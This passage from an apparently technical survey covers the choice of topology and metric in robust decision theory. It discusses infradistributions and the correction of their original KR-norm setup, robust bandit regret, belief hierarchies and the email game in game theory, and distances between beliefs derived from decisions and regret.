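Updating causes trouble for agents that use credal sets this way. In the earlier dilation example, an agent valued a coin bet (win $1.10 on heads, lose $1 on tails) at 5 cents, but declined it after hearing either announcement linking the coin to a cube's size.

Kosoy and Appel prevent such reversals by replacing each distribution with a pair (m, b). The *measure* m is a probability distribution multiplied by a weight λ ≥ 0, and the *offset* b ≥ 0 is a payoff that the agent counts whatever happens. Under this pair, a payoff function f has the value m(f) + b, where m(f) is the integral of f under m. When the agent observes an event, it updates in three steps.

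1. Restrict each measure to the outcomes that the observation allows, without rescaling it.
2. Add to each offset the payoff that the agent would have expected from the outcomes now ruled out.
3. Shift all the offsets by one common amount and rescale all the pairs by one common factor, so that sure payoffs of 0 and 1 have worst-case values of 0 and 1.

Let p be the probability that the cube is small, which can be anything from 0 to 1, and suppose the agent planned to accept the bet after either announcement. It then hears that the coin landed heads if and only if the cube is small. This leaves a measure of p/2 on heads and (1 − p)/2 on tails. The other announcement would have contributed 0.55 − 1.05p dollars, which goes into the offset. Accepting now contributes 1.05p − 0.50 dollars, so the total is 5 cents for every p. Declining contributes nothing and leaves a total that could be as low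 as −50 cents. The agent therefore accepts, as it had planned. (The third step doesn't affect the ranking.)

The offset makes this possible because it records what was at stake under the other announcement. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also identifies the offset as the difference between its method and using credal sets directly.

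### Two descriptions of one belief

An *infradistribution* is a closed convex set of these pairs that meets a few further conditions. It gives each continuous payoff f the worst-case value

h(f) = inf (m(f) + b), over all pairs (m, b) in the set

One can also define an infradistribution by the function h alone. This function must be

- **monotone:** raising a payoff never lowers its value;
- **concave:** a mixture of two payoffs is worth at least the same mixture of their values;
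- **normalised:** h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1;
- **continuous:** payoffs that differ little everywhere have similar values.

For example, suppose the probability that the next cube is small lies between 0.25 and 0.417, as in Walley's model after 3 of 10 cubes were small. A ticket that pays $1 if the cube is small is then worth 25 cents, and one that pays $1 if it is large is worth 58 cents. Together they are worth $1, more than the sum of their separate values. Under a single probability distribution, the separate values would add up to $1, because expectations are linear.

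Collecting every pair for which m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for all f recovers the set from h. This includes pairs that never determine a worst case. In the original version, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so some of these pairs have a *signed measure*, one that is negative in places. For example, the value of a pair with a measure of −0.3 on one outcome and an offset of 0.3 is never negative, so adding it to another pair can't lower any value. In general, the offset must be at least as large as the total negative mass.

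The two descriptions match only if closing a set leaves its worst-case values unchanged. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy treats a credal set and its closed convex hull as equivalent for practical purposes. But which sets are closed depends on which sequences of measures converge, and the original version got this wrong.

### The error in the original version

The 2020 text measured the size of a signed measure m by its *KR norm*, the largest value of m(f) among functions f that stay between −1 and 1 and change by at most 1 per unit of ground distance. For two probability distributions on a small enough space, such as edges from 0 to 2 cm, the KR norm of their difference is the order-1 Wasserstein distance. In January 2024, a commenter called harfe pointed out that the space of signed measures is incomplete under this norm. Harfe also pointed out that the space's *dual*, the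 set of linear functions on it that are continuous under the norm, is not the space of continuous functions, which the theory required it to be. Kosoy and Appel's text now omits the norm's definition and uses the weak topology.

The problem with the dual shows up with cubes. Describe each cube by the area x of one face, from 0 to 1 cm², so that its edge is √x. For each n, take the signed measure

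mₙ = n × (point mass at 1/n² − point mass at 0)

A function that changes by at most 1 per unit of area differs by at most 1/n² between these two points. The KR norm of mₙ is therefore n/n² = 1/n, so the measures converge to zero in this norm. But the integral of the edge length against mₙ is n·√(1/n²) = 1 for every n.

If the agent measures distance by edge, |√x − √y|, the two points are 1/n apart instead of 1/n². The norm of mₙ is then 1 for every n, and the contradiction disappears. Edge length is now a *Lipschitz* function, meaning its change per unit of distance is bounded. However, the square root of the edge is not Lipschitz under the edge metric, and point masses at edges of 1/n² and 0 produce the same contradiction for it. Under the KR norm, the dual contains exactly the Lipschitz functions, and on any infinite compact space, some continuous functions are not Lipschitz, whatever the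 metric. The metric would therefore determine which payoffs an agent could evaluate continuously, even among metrics with the same topology.

This could exclude an agent's own goals. In reinforcement learning, the outcomes are infinite histories of actions and observations, and a common metric sets the distance between two histories to γᵗ, where t is the step at which they first differ and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.95 per step. If two histories first differ at step 100, their total discounted rewards can differ by more than 200 times the distance between them. This ratio grows without limit as t increases, so the total discounted reward is not Lipschitz, although it is continuous.

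A separate defect is that the space of finite signed measures is incomplete under the KR norm. Suppose we start with a mass of +1 at 1/2 and −1 at 3/8, then add +1 at 1/4 and −1 at 3/16, and keep adding pairs, halving both positions each time. The distance between the two points halves with each pair, so the KR norms of the pairs shrink fast enough for the running totals to form a Cauchy sequence. But their limit would need a mass of +1 at each of infinitely many points, which no finite signed measure has.

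The weak topology also applies to signed measures, with integrals replacing expectations. The measures mₙ don't converge to zero in this topology, because the integrals of √x against them don't converge to zero. The dual is now exactly the space of continuous functions, which is the same whether we describe cubes by edge length, face area or volume. If the integrals of every continuous function against a sequence of signed measures converge, the sequence converges to a finite signed measure.

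The duality between sets and functions depends on this dual space. Suppose a pair lies outside a closed, convex, upper-complete set (one that contains all the pairs that can't lower a value). Showing that h excludes the pair requires a payoff to which the pair assigns a lower value than any member of the set does. The Hahn–Banach theorem supplies a continuous linear function that separates the pair from the set, and in the weak topology every such function comes from a continuous payoff. No metric can replace the weak topology here, because no metric generates it on the space of all signed measures when the outcome space is infinite and compact.

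### What the error left intact

The KR distance generates the weak topology on measures without negative parts, so the mistake didn't affect which sequences of ordinary beliefs converge. It also mattered less for pairs with signed measures than the counterexample suggests. The measure mₙ has a negative mass of n, so a permitted pair can contain it only if the offset is at least n. These offsets grow without limit, so the pairs don't converge.

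The same reasoning covers every sequence of permitted pairs that converges under the KR norm.

1. The offsets converge, so they are bounded, and so is the negative mass.
2. The total mass also converges, because the constant function 1 is Lipschitz. The positive mass is therefore bounded too.
3. Some Lipschitz function approximates any given continuous function to within ε everywhere. When mass is bounded, replacing one by the other changes integrals by at most a fixed multiple of ε, so the integrals of all continuous functions converge.

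The Krein–Šmulian theorem, a standard result on convex sets, helps show that the same convex sets of permitted pairs are closed under both definitions. The correction repaired the space used in the proofs but left the infradistributions unchanged.

The theory also uses "Lipschitz" in a harmless sense that requires no distance between outcomes. Many results require that if two payoffs never differ by more than some amount, their values differ by at most λ times that amount. This condition compares payoffs by their largest difference (the *sup norm*), and λ limits the weights of the measures that determine worst cases. On a finite outcome space, every function is Lipschitz under every metric, so the error did not affect finite implementations.

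### Choosing a topology

An infradistribution gives values only to continuous payoffs, so an agent can update on an event with a sharp boundary only if a payoff of 1 inside the event and 0 outside is continuous. On the interval from 0 to 2 cm, only the whole interval and the empty set meet this condition. An agent told that an edge is "at most 1 cm" has to use a gradual version, such as a likelihood that falls from 1 to 0 between 1.00 and 1.01 cm. The width of that slope is a further choice. A robot with a finite list of possible actions and observations avoids the problem, because it can update on any event about a finite stretch of its history.

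The theory places a similar requirement on *kernels*, which give a belief about one quantity for each value of another. As the input approaches a limit, each payoff's value must approach its value at that limit. This rules out the earlier sensor that reports only whether a cutting machine's setting is above 1 cm. The requirement removes the instability the sensor caused, but only by excluding what may be a good description of a real device.

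The agent could change the topology instead. If it treats settings up to 1 cm and settings above 1 cm as two separate pieces, the sensor becomes continuous, because the settings 1.1, 1.01, 1.001 and so on no longer converge to 1 cm. A standard theorem shows that the agent can do the same for any event in a *Polish space*, a space whose topology comes from some complete separable metric. The change doesn't alter which events have probabilities. An agent that starts with only those events therefore has many topologies to choose from, and each allows different observations.

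The original theory covered only compact spaces, but Kosoy and Appel later extended it to Polish spaces, which include the range of all positive edge lengths. The extended version allows any bounded continuous payoff, positive or negative. Its sets no longer need pairs with signed measures, because no such pair has a value of at least zero for every payoff. (The separation argument still takes place among signed measures.)

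The extension limits how ignorant an agent can be by adding the condition that the measures in an infradistribution belong to a compact set. They must therefore be tight, like the forecasts discussed earlier. An agent that knows nothing about the size of a cube can't represent this by the set of all distributions over positive edge lengths, because for any bound, some of them put all their mass on longer edges. It can use the set of all distributions over edges from 0 to 2 cm.

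Splitting the range at 1 cm causes the same difficulty. An agent that knows only that an edge is longer than 1 cm and at most 2 cm would need to include the certainty that it is 1.1 cm, the certainty that it is 1.01 cm, then 1.001 cm and so on, and after the split this sequence no longer has a limit. In the ordinary topology, the agent can represent what it knows if it also allows for an edge of exactly 1 cm, which doesn't change the worst-case value of any continuous payoff.

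### Distances between infradistributions

To say how close two infradistributions are, Kosoy and Appel generalise the KR distance:

d(h, h′) = sup |h(f) − h′(f)| / max(1, L(f), ‖f‖)

Here L(f) is the fastest rate at which the payoff changes per unit of ground distance, and ‖f‖ is its largest absolute value. Suppose one agent knows only that a cube's edge is between 1.0 and 1.9 cm, and another only that it is between 1.0 and 2.0 cm. The distance between their beliefs is 0.1 if outcomes are measured by edge in centimetres, and 1.141 if they are measured by volume in cubic centimetres. But Kosoy and Appel prove that all complete metrics with the same topology on outcomes give the same convergent sequences of infradistributions. After the correction, the metric still determines numerical distances but no longer affects convergence.

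A topology on outcomes doesn't settle every question about the convergence of beliefs, even when there is only one possible outcome. Suppose the n-th belief assigns every sure payoff its face value, except that each dollar of loss beyond n dollars counts double. For any fixed payoff, the assigned value equals the face value once n is large enough. But the distance between the n-th belief and one that always assigns face value is 1 for every n, because the average dollar of a sufficiently large loss counts almost double under the n-th belief. For ordinary probability distributions, convergence of the expectation of every bounded continuous function would be enough for convergence.

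A later introduction to the theory, which uses only credal sets, shows why the choice matters for learning. It defines the distance between credal sets over histories using total variation, and states that an agent's predictions change continuously with its policy. Under total variation, this claim is false. A policy that takes action A for n steps and action B from then on approaches the policy of always taking A as n grows. But the two policies eventually produce different histories, so the total variation distance between their predictions is 1 for every n. The accompanying proof uses the weak topology, under which the claim is true. The predictions are at most γⁿ apart in KR distance, where γ is the constant in the metric on histories.

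### Learning with partial hypotheses

Recent work tests the theory on *bandit* problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks an option and sees an outcome. Each hypothesis gives a credal set of outcomes for each option, and an adversary can pick a different member of the set each time. The agent's *regret* over T rounds is T times the best worst-case reward under the true hypothesis, minus the agent's expected total reward. Appel and Kosoy don't compare the agent with the best action in hindsight because, for some multi-stage problems, that kind of regret must grow exponentially with the number of stages.

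Earlier research on robust reinforcement learning mostly assumed that the sets were balls under some metric or divergence, and that the agent could train on the distributions at their centres. Appel and Kosoy drop both assumptions. A hypothesis can be any suitable closed convex set, so defining its shape doesn't require a metric.

They still need a distance to decide whether a hypothesis fits the agent's current beliefs. They use the Hellinger distance, which doesn't depend on a reference measure, and apply it in one direction. For each distribution in the agent's belief, they measure the distance to the closest distribution in the hypothesis, then take the largest of these distances. Suppose the agent believes that a cube is small with probability exactly 0.3, and a hypothesis allows anything from 0.25 to 0.417. The distance from belief to hypothesis is 0, because the hypothesis allows what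 the agent believes. The distance in the other direction is about 0.09.

With this method, Appel and Kosoy prove that regret in problems with finitely many states grows roughly as √T, where T is the number of episodes. The earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

Like total variation, the Hellinger distance ignores how close outcomes are to each other. An agent can still allow for small errors by widening a precise prediction to include every distribution over edge lengths within 0.1 cm of it. The content of the hypothesis then depends on the metric, so an agent that instead allows an error of 0.1 cm³ in volume would be learning a different hypothesis.

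Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, find a case where an efficient algorithm achieves regret of about √T. They define credal sets as closed in the weak topology, but their result uses much more structure. The options and outcomes each form a ball in Euclidean space, and each hypothesis constrains the average outcome with linear equations that depend on the option. Several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard, so they probably have no efficient algorithm.

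The regret bound also depends on a number S, which measures how far the equations are from only just touching the ball of outcomes, and it grows polynomially in 1/S. Suppose the outcomes form a disc of radius 1 and a hypothesis says that the average outcome lies on a certain line. The largest possible S is then half the length of the chord that the line cuts from the disc. This is 1 for a line through the centre and about 0.14 for a line 0.99 from the centre. In the second case, misjudging the line's position by 0.001 moves the ends of the chord by about 0.007, so a small error in what the agent has learned can have a larger effect on its predicted worst case.

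Kosoy and Pathak show that moving the ball or rescaling it evenly leaves S unchanged. A nonlinear change of coordinates, however, changes which hypotheses the agent can express. In van Fraassen's factory, the hypothesis that the average edge is 1 cm allows an average volume anywhere from 1 to 4 cm³. The upper value occurs when half the cubes have an edge of 0 and half have an edge of 2 cm. An agent whose equations are about average volume can't express the hypothesis that the average edge is 1 cm, even though it uses the same topology on cubes as an agent whose equations are about average edge.

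## Beliefs about other agents' beliefs

A bidder in an auction for an iron cube is uncertain about the cube's size and about what a rival will bid. The rival's bid depends on the rival's belief about the size, on what the rival thinks the first bidder believes, and so on without end. The first bidder is uncertain about these beliefs too, so the outcome space has to include them. Game theorists have asked which beliefs about beliefs are possible and when two of them are close, and both answers can depend on the structure they assume.

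### Hierarchies and types

Let Θ be the set of possible facts about the world, such as the cube's possible sizes. For two players, a *belief hierarchy* is an endless list of beliefs:

- δ₁ is a belief about Θ;
- δ₂ is a belief about Θ and the other player's δ₁;
- δ₃ is a belief about Θ and the other player's δ₁ and δ₂, and so on.

A hierarchy is *coherent* if its levels agree where they overlap. For example, the belief about Θ contained in δ₂ must be δ₁.

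In 1967 the economist John Harsanyi proposed a much shorter description. A *type space* lists possible *types* for each player and gives each type a single probability distribution over Θ and the other player's types. Suppose an inspector has seen whether a cube is small or large, and a buyer has not. The inspector has two types, "saw small" and "saw large". The buyer has one type, which gives probability 1/2 to a small cube with a "saw small" inspector and 1/2 to a large cube with a "saw large" inspector. These types determine the whole hierarchy. For example, an inspector who saw a small cube is certain that it is small, that the buyer thinks the chances are even, and that the buyer is certain that the inspector knows the size.

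This type space leaves out many beliefs, such as a buyer's suspicion that the inspector misread the ruler. A *universal type space* includes every belief that a type space can describe. Every type space over the same Θ maps into it in exactly one way that preserves the players' beliefs.

### Where the topology enters

Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved in 1985 that if Θ is a compact topological space, the coherent hierarchies form a universal type space. (Players must also be certain that the others' hierarchies are coherent, certain that the others are certain of this, and so on.) Heifetz and Samet (1998), in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, explain where the proof needs a topology. A coherent hierarchy gives a probability to every event that involves finitely many levels of the other player's beliefs. To be a type, it must also provide one countably additive distribution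 over the other player's complete hierarchies, and the proof uses the topology to show that it does.

This can fail if a sequence of finite-level events shrinks to the empty set while their probabilities stay above some positive number, because countable additivity requires those probabilities to shrink to zero. Compactness rules this out, because nested, non-empty closed sets in a compact space always have a point in common. Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel showed in 1993 that a complete separable metric on Θ is also enough. Cube sizes meet this condition whether we measure them by edge or by volume, and both descriptions allow the same hierarchies.

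Heifetz and Samet then constructed a universal type space using only events, with no topology. They went through every type space over Θ, wrote out the hierarchy of each type, and collected the results. Each hierarchy came from a type that already had a countably additive distribution, so they could carry that distribution over instead of building one from the separate levels. Heifetz and Samet had shown in other work that no universal space exists when players' all-or-nothing knowledge replaces their probabilities, so the construction does not extend to every kind of belief.

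### A coherent hierarchy that is not a type

The topology-free space can be smaller than the set of coherent hierarchies. Heifetz and Samet prove this in *Coherent beliefs are not always types* (1999), with a counterexample based on a 1948 construction by Erik Sparre Andersen and Børge Jessen.

1. Take sets of numbers between 0 and 1, each containing the next: A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂ and so on. Choose them so that no number belongs to all of them, but any ordinary measurable set that covers one of them has length 1.
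2. Consider a sequence x₀, x₁, x₂, … with each x_k in A_k. For every n, let the belief about the first n numbers be that they are all equal, with their common value spread evenly over A₍ₙ₋₁₎.
3. These beliefs are coherent, because dropping the last number from one of them gives the previous one.
4. A belief about the whole sequence would have to be certain that all the numbers are equal. Their common value would then belong to every A_k, and no number does.

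Heifetz and Samet turn such sequences into hierarchies by using each term for a different level. The true state is s₀, one player is certain that it is s₁, that player is certain that the other is certain that it is s₂, and so on. They also rearrange the sets so that they can use the same Θ at every level. The resulting hierarchy is coherent, but no type in any type space has it.

They also show how to reduce the coherent hierarchies to the universal space. They first remove every hierarchy whose finite-level probabilities do not extend to a countably additive distribution. They then remove every hierarchy that does not assign probability 1 to the other player's hierarchy being among those that remain, and repeat this step until there are none left to remove. This may take more than an ordinary infinite sequence of rounds.

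The sets A_k are unusual because they do not all have well-defined lengths. If they did, each would have length 1, and so would their intersection. The space Θ in the counterexample has a metric, but no complete metric generates its topology, because otherwise Brandenburger and Dekel's theorem would apply. A modeller who describes facts by ordinary measurements will not meet this problem, but the counterexample shows that "every coherent belief is possible" is a theorem about certain spaces and does not follow from the laws of probability.

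### The email game

Even when everyone agrees on which hierarchies are possible, it can be unclear which ones are close to each other. The standard example is Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 email game, given here in the version from Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*. Two players each choose whether to attack or hold back, and their payoffs depend on a number θ.

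| Player's choice | Other player attacks | Other player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | θ | θ − 1 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |

An action is *rationalizable* if it survives repeated elimination of actions that are not a best response to any belief about the other player's remaining actions. Suppose it is common knowledge that θ is 0.4, meaning that both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on. Attacking is then a best response if the other player attacks with a probability of at least 0.6. Both actions are rationalizable, since each is a best response to itself.

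Now suppose θ is equally likely to be 0.4 or −0.4, and only player 1 learns which. If θ is 0.4, player 1's computer sends a message to player 2's, and each computer automatically answers every message it receives. Each message is lost with probability 1/2, and a loss ends the exchange. The players see how many messages their own computers sent and received, and then choose.

1. If θ is −0.4, attacking loses whatever player 2 does, so player 1 holds back.
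2. If player 2 has received nothing, the probability that θ is −0.4 is 2/3. Player 1 holds back in that case, so attacking has an expected payoff of at most −0.8, and player 2 holds back too.
3. If player 1 has sent one message and had no answer, the probability that the message was lost is 2/3, and the probability that the answer was lost is 1/3. Player 2 therefore attacks with a probability of at most 1/3. This is below 0.6, so player 1 holds back.
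4. The same reasoning applies to a player 2 whose answer got no reply, and so on for every number of messages.

A player whose computer has handled k messages knows that θ is 0.4, knows that the other player knows it, and so on for k levels. As k grows, each level of the player's belief hierarchy approaches what it would be under common knowledge. But attacking is rationalizable under common knowledge and not after any finite number of messages.

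More reliable messaging would not lead the players to attack. If messages are lost with probability ε, the probability that a player's unanswered message was lost is 1/(2 − ε), which is always above 1/2. The probability that the other player attacks is therefore below 1/2, less than the 0.6 needed to justify attacking. With a loss rate of one in a million, the computers would send about a million messages on average when θ is 0.4, and neither player would attack.

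### Small changes that select any action

In the *product topology*, hierarchies converge when each level converges separately in the weak topology. Email players who have exchanged more and more messages therefore converge to common knowledge. Weinstein and Yildiz show that a different sequence of hierarchies can converge to the same limit with the opposite behaviour. Replacing −0.4 with 1.2, a value at which attacking is best whatever the other player does, reverses the chain of reasoning. After an unanswered message, a player now gives probability at least 2/3 to the other attacking, so everyone attacks. (This requires a loss rate above 1/3, since 1/(2 − ε) must exceed 0.6.) Two players' hierarchies can thus match common knowledge for the first thousand levels, yet one player must attack and the other must hold back.

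Their theorem generalises this example. It assumes *richness*, which means that for every action, some value of θ makes that action strictly best whatever the others do. If an action is rationalizable for a type from a finite type space, then there are types arbitrarily close to that type in the product topology for which the action is the only rationalizable one. The proof builds such types level by level.

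1. For each action, richness provides a type that is certain that this action is strictly best.
2. Suppose action a is the only best response to some belief about θ and the other player's action. Construct a type with the same belief about θ, but replace each action of the other player with a type for which that action is strictly best. The new type has the same first-level belief, and a is now its only rationalizable action.
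3. Repeat the construction one level higher each time. After k rounds, the first k levels match the original hierarchy, and only higher levels have changed.

If a is merely tied for best at the start, a tiny probability that θ makes a strictly best will break the tie.

Ordinary beliefs can be enough to select an action. Weinstein and Yildiz describe an example by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin in which each player has a very accurate private estimate of θ and also sees a much less accurate public forecast. As the errors shrink, players attack only when θ is above a threshold c, which solves c = Φ(√π·(c − y)), where y is the forecast and Φ is the normal distribution function. If θ is 0.4, a forecast of 0.6 gives a threshold of about 0.29, so both players attack, while a forecast of 0.4 gives a threshold of about 0.71, so neither does. The forecast hardly changes either player's estimate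 of θ, but it determines what they do because both have seen it.

Economists often narrow down a game's outcomes with a *refinement*, such as a rule that picks the equilibrium that is best for everyone. Weinstein and Yildiz prove that, under richness, a refinement's prediction is robust in the product topology only if it holds for every rationalizable strategy, so the refinement adds no robust predictions. Predictions that hold for every rationalizable strategy are robust because a small enough change never makes a new action rationalizable.

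### Topologies that keep behaviour continuous

Another response to the email game is to deny that its players are close to common knowledge. Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2006), in *Topologies on types*, define closeness by behaviour. They call an action ε-rationalizable if it survives the same elimination when players accept any action whose expected payoff is within ε of the best. Each type has a smallest ε at which a given action survives. Types converge in their *strategic topology* if this number converges for every action in every game.

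In the email game, the smallest ε for attacking is 0 under common knowledge. For any player whose computer has handled at least one message, it is 4/15 (about 0.27), however many messages follow. The email players therefore do not converge to common knowledge in the strategic topology. Dekel and colleagues prove that convergence in the product topology prevents the smallest ε from jumping up in the limit. The smallest ε can still jump down, as it does here, but convergence in the strategic topology rules that out too.

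The choice of topology also changes which types are typical. In the product topology, the types with a single rationalizable action form an open and dense set when payoffs are rich, so every type is arbitrarily close to one whose behaviour is determined. In the strategic topology, some types with several rationalizable actions have a neighbourhood in which every type has several. Types from finite type spaces are dense in both topologies, which supports the common practice of using small models. But if the players in those finite models must have a common prior, the types are dense only in the product topology.

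The strategic topology also requires choices. Dekel and colleagues bound the payoffs, because with unbounded payoffs even a tiny difference in beliefs could matter enormously, and no type would approximate any other. They also assume that Θ is finite, and they note that if Θ is infinite, the topology on types depends on the topology on Θ.

They do not describe their topology in terms of beliefs, so it is hard to tell whether two hierarchies are close by looking at them. *Uniform topologies on types* (2010), by Chen and colleagues, introduces the *uniform-weak topology*, which compares beliefs directly. Two hierarchies are within ε if their beliefs at every level are within ε in the Prokhorov metric. Convergence in this topology guarantees that behaviour converges too.

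Suppose a loudspeaker announces when θ is 0.4, and each player independently has a 10% chance of missing the announcement. A player who hears it knows θ and gives probability 0.9 to the other having heard it, so that player's hierarchy is within 0.1 of common knowledge at every level. Attacking is still rationalizable, since it earns 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.30 if everyone who hears the announcement attacks. By contrast, in the email game with a loss rate of 1/2, the distance from common knowledge at deep enough levels is 2/3, even after a million messages.

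| Topology | What has to converge | Do the email players approach common knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Product | each level separately | yes |
| Strategic | the smallest ε for every action in every game | no |
| Uniform-weak | all levels at the same rate | no |

Comparing all levels at once can also bring back the dependence on a ground metric. As with the merging of forecasts, the choice between edge and volume makes no difference in van Fraassen's factory but can matter if cubes can be any size. Suppose one player is certain that the edge is 1 cm, that the other player is certain it is 2 cm, that the other is certain the first is certain it is 3 cm, and so on. Adding 1/n cm to every number gives a sequence of altered hierarchies. If cubes are compared by edge, this sequence converges to the original hierarchy as n grows, because every level is off by 1/n cm. If they are compared by volume,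 it does not converge to the original, because level k is off by about 3k²/n cm³, so for every n the deep levels are at the maximum Prokhorov distance of 1. In the product topology, the sequence converges to the original under both metrics.

### What a modeller can know

Weinstein and Yildiz defend the product topology as a description of what a researcher can find out about players' beliefs. A researcher cannot ask players about infinitely many levels of belief, and players have probably worked out only a few levels themselves. If the researcher observes the first k levels with a little noise, every hierarchy that fits those observations remains possible, and the product topology treats exactly these hierarchies as close. It also agrees with the usual notion of a small change in standard models, where beliefs vary continuously with signals.

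*Uniform topologies on types* gives the case for the strategic topology. It is the coarsest topology of its kind in which rationalizable behaviour is continuous, so if an analyst allows any larger class of small changes, some prediction will not be robust. This result shows how much the analyst must know for predictions to be safe, but the analyst still has to get that knowledge. Checking closeness in the uniform-weak topology requires information about every level of belief, which Weinstein and Yildiz say researchers lack. The two sides' theorems are compatible because they address different questions, namely what a researcher can verify and what would have to be true for behaviour to be stable.

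A researcher may also have reasons to think some belief hierarchies improbable. Suppose they assign a 99% probability to common knowledge that θ is 0.4 and 1% to the email game, then confirm that player 1's beliefs match common knowledge for ten levels. In the email game, this happens only if θ is 0.4 and the first ten messages arrive, which has a probability of 1/2,048, so the researcher's probability for the email game falls to about one in 200,000. As with the brittleness of Bayesian posteriors, the worst case is close in the chosen topology but may be very improbable.

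Weinstein and Yildiz accept this reasoning when there really is an earlier stage, before the players receive their information, and the researcher has a justified prior about it. But they argue that in many situations the players simply have beliefs, and the earlier stage is a modelling device. *Consistencies of Beliefs* (2025) similarly interprets a type space as a collection of the players' beliefs, and replaces the idea of a common prior with a form of consistency among them. On that reading, a common prior does not by itself give a researcher probabilities for the rival models.

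The richness assumption is easier to challenge. It requires dropping every common-knowledge assumption about payoffs, and Penta (2013) considers this an unnecessarily demanding test in many settings. If it is common knowledge that θ is between 0 and 1, neither version of the email story can start, because neither attacking nor holding back is ever best regardless of what the other player does. Both actions then remain rationalizable for every type. Penta extends the theorem to arbitrary sets of possible payoffs, so a modeller can drop just the assumptions that are in doubt.

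Weinstein and Yildiz also assume that players reason through infinitely many levels and that everyone believes this of everyone else. Heifetz and Kets (2013), in *Robust Multiplicity with a Grain of Naiveté*, show that if players think it even slightly possible that others reason to a limited depth, having several rationalizable actions can be robust too.

The original theorem covers games in which players move once, and it extends to games with several stages only under the assumption that players sometimes make the wrong move by accident. Ziwei Wang's *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* (2026) studies games with several stages directly. It identifies which strategies a small change in beliefs can single out, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a theorem like Weinstein and Yildiz's to hold. These conditions depend on what players know about payoffs,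 so a modeller has to justify that part of the model as well as the topology.

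## How a metric can be chosen, and what follows for claims of robustness

An agent could base its judgment of which errors count as small on the decision it faces, on data about past errors, or on what several metrics have in common. Each approach replaces part of the choice of metric with something easier to defend, but none removes that choice completely.

### Deriving the distance from the decision

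Suppose an agent will choose an action a and incur a loss f(a, x) when the outcome is x. It can measure the distance between two beliefs by the largest difference they make to the expected loss of any available action:

D(P, Q) = sup_a |E_P[f(a, x)] − E_Q[f(a, x)]|

This distance limits the harm from acting on a wrong belief. Let P be the agent's belief and Q the truth, and let a_P and a_Q be the best actions under each. Then

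E_Q[f(a_P)] ≤ E_P[f(a_P)] + D ≤ E_P[f(a_Q)] + D ≤ E_Q[f(a_Q)] + 2D

The outer steps replace one belief with the other, which changes an expected loss by at most D. The middle step holds because a_P is best under P. The agent's expected loss is therefore at most 2D higher than it would have been with the right belief.

The loss depends on the actual cube, so D is the same whether we describe cubes by edge length or by volume. But D does depend on the decision. A buyer who values iron at $1 per cm³ and must accept or decline the next cube cares only about its mean volume. The belief flat over edge length gives a mean of 2 cm³ and the one flat over volume gives 4 cm³, so the two beliefs are $2 apart for this buyer. For someone who loses $1 if the cube doesn't fit a 1 cm slot, they are 37.5 cents apart.

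Different beliefs can also be at distance zero. For the buyer, a flat belief over volume is equivalent to certainty that the volume is 4 cm³. *Towards the full information chain theory* (2013) explains that D is a metric only if the class of losses is rich enough to distinguish all beliefs. Researchers usually enlarge the class to make the distance easier to work with.

One such enlargement gives the order-1 Wasserstein distance, which, as noted earlier, is D for the class of every loss f that changes by at most 1 per unit of ground distance d. Half of this is quick to prove. For any transport plan π from P to Q,

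E_P[f] − E_Q[f] = ∫ (f(x) − f(y)) dπ(x, y) ≤ ∫ d(x, y) dπ(x, y)

Taking the optimal transport plan shows that D is at most the Wasserstein distance. The two are equal by the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem. *Stability of Two-Stage Stochastic Programs Under Problem-Dependent Costs* (Peyrouset and Tran, 2026) starts from this theorem. If the agent's own losses change by at most L per unit of ground distance, it loses at most 2L times the Wasserstein distance by acting on the wrong belief.

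Enlarging the class of losses can make the bound much too high. By volume, the two flat beliefs are 2 cm³ apart and the buyer's L is $1 per cm³, which gives the correct D of $2. By edge, they are 0.5 cm apart and L is $12 per cm, which gives only an upper limit of $6. The class for the edge metric includes many losses the buyer will never face.

Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, use the agent's losses instead. Their ambiguity set contains the beliefs under which no available action has an expected loss more than ε above its estimate from the data. Beliefs under which actions have lower expected losses than estimated stay in the set, because they cannot raise the worst case. The required ε shrinks roughly as N^(−1/2) with N observations, however many numbers each observation contains,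 whereas the standard radius for a Wasserstein ball shrinks as N^(−1/10) when each observation contains ten numbers.

This set has no ground metric, but it still depends on coordinates because Fang and colleagues also limit the expected squared length of the outcome vector. For example, if cubes can be any size, a limit on the expected squared edge allows beliefs under which the expected squared volume is infinite.

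A loss-based distance also makes one kind of robustness claim nearly automatic, because by definition, switching to any belief within ε of the agent's own changes each expected loss by at most ε. The agent still needs grounds for claiming that the truth lies within ε of its belief. Past data can provide them if the next cube comes from the same process, but if the factory is about to replace its machine, knowing the losses does not help the agent decide which new beliefs are plausible.

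### Distances based on regret

A decision can also determine the distance between outcomes. Suppose a shop stocks 150 units, an unsold unit costs $1 and a missed sale costs $5. Demand of 100 and demand of 200 are both 50 units from that, but the first costs the shop $50 and the second $250. Peyrouset and Tran discuss transport costs built from *regret*, the extra loss from having prepared for the wrong outcome. Regret is not a metric because it is not symmetric. Preparing for 200 and getting 150 costs $50, while the reverse costs $250.

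Standard stability theorems assume a metric, so Peyrouset and Tran argue directly from transport plans. They make the cost symmetric by averaging it over the two directions. If regret is never more than β times this cost, and the losses meet some regularity conditions, the best achievable expected losses under two beliefs differ by at most β times the minimum transport cost between them. Some conditions on the losses are unavoidable, because regret leaves out losses that no action could prevent. For example, a tax on every unit of demand would change the best achievable loss without changing any regret.

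*Decision-Focused Optimal Transport* (2026) calls the classical distances "decision-blind" and asks how much regret is unavoidable if a population changes while earlier decisions stay in place. The answer depends on which individuals change. Suppose that this year and next, half of a clinic's patients need drug A and the other half need drug B. If nobody's needs change, keeping this year's prescriptions causes no regret, but if all the patients switch groups, every prescription is wrong. In both cases the two yearly distributions are identical, so every distance between them is zero.

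### Watson and Holmes's test of a decision

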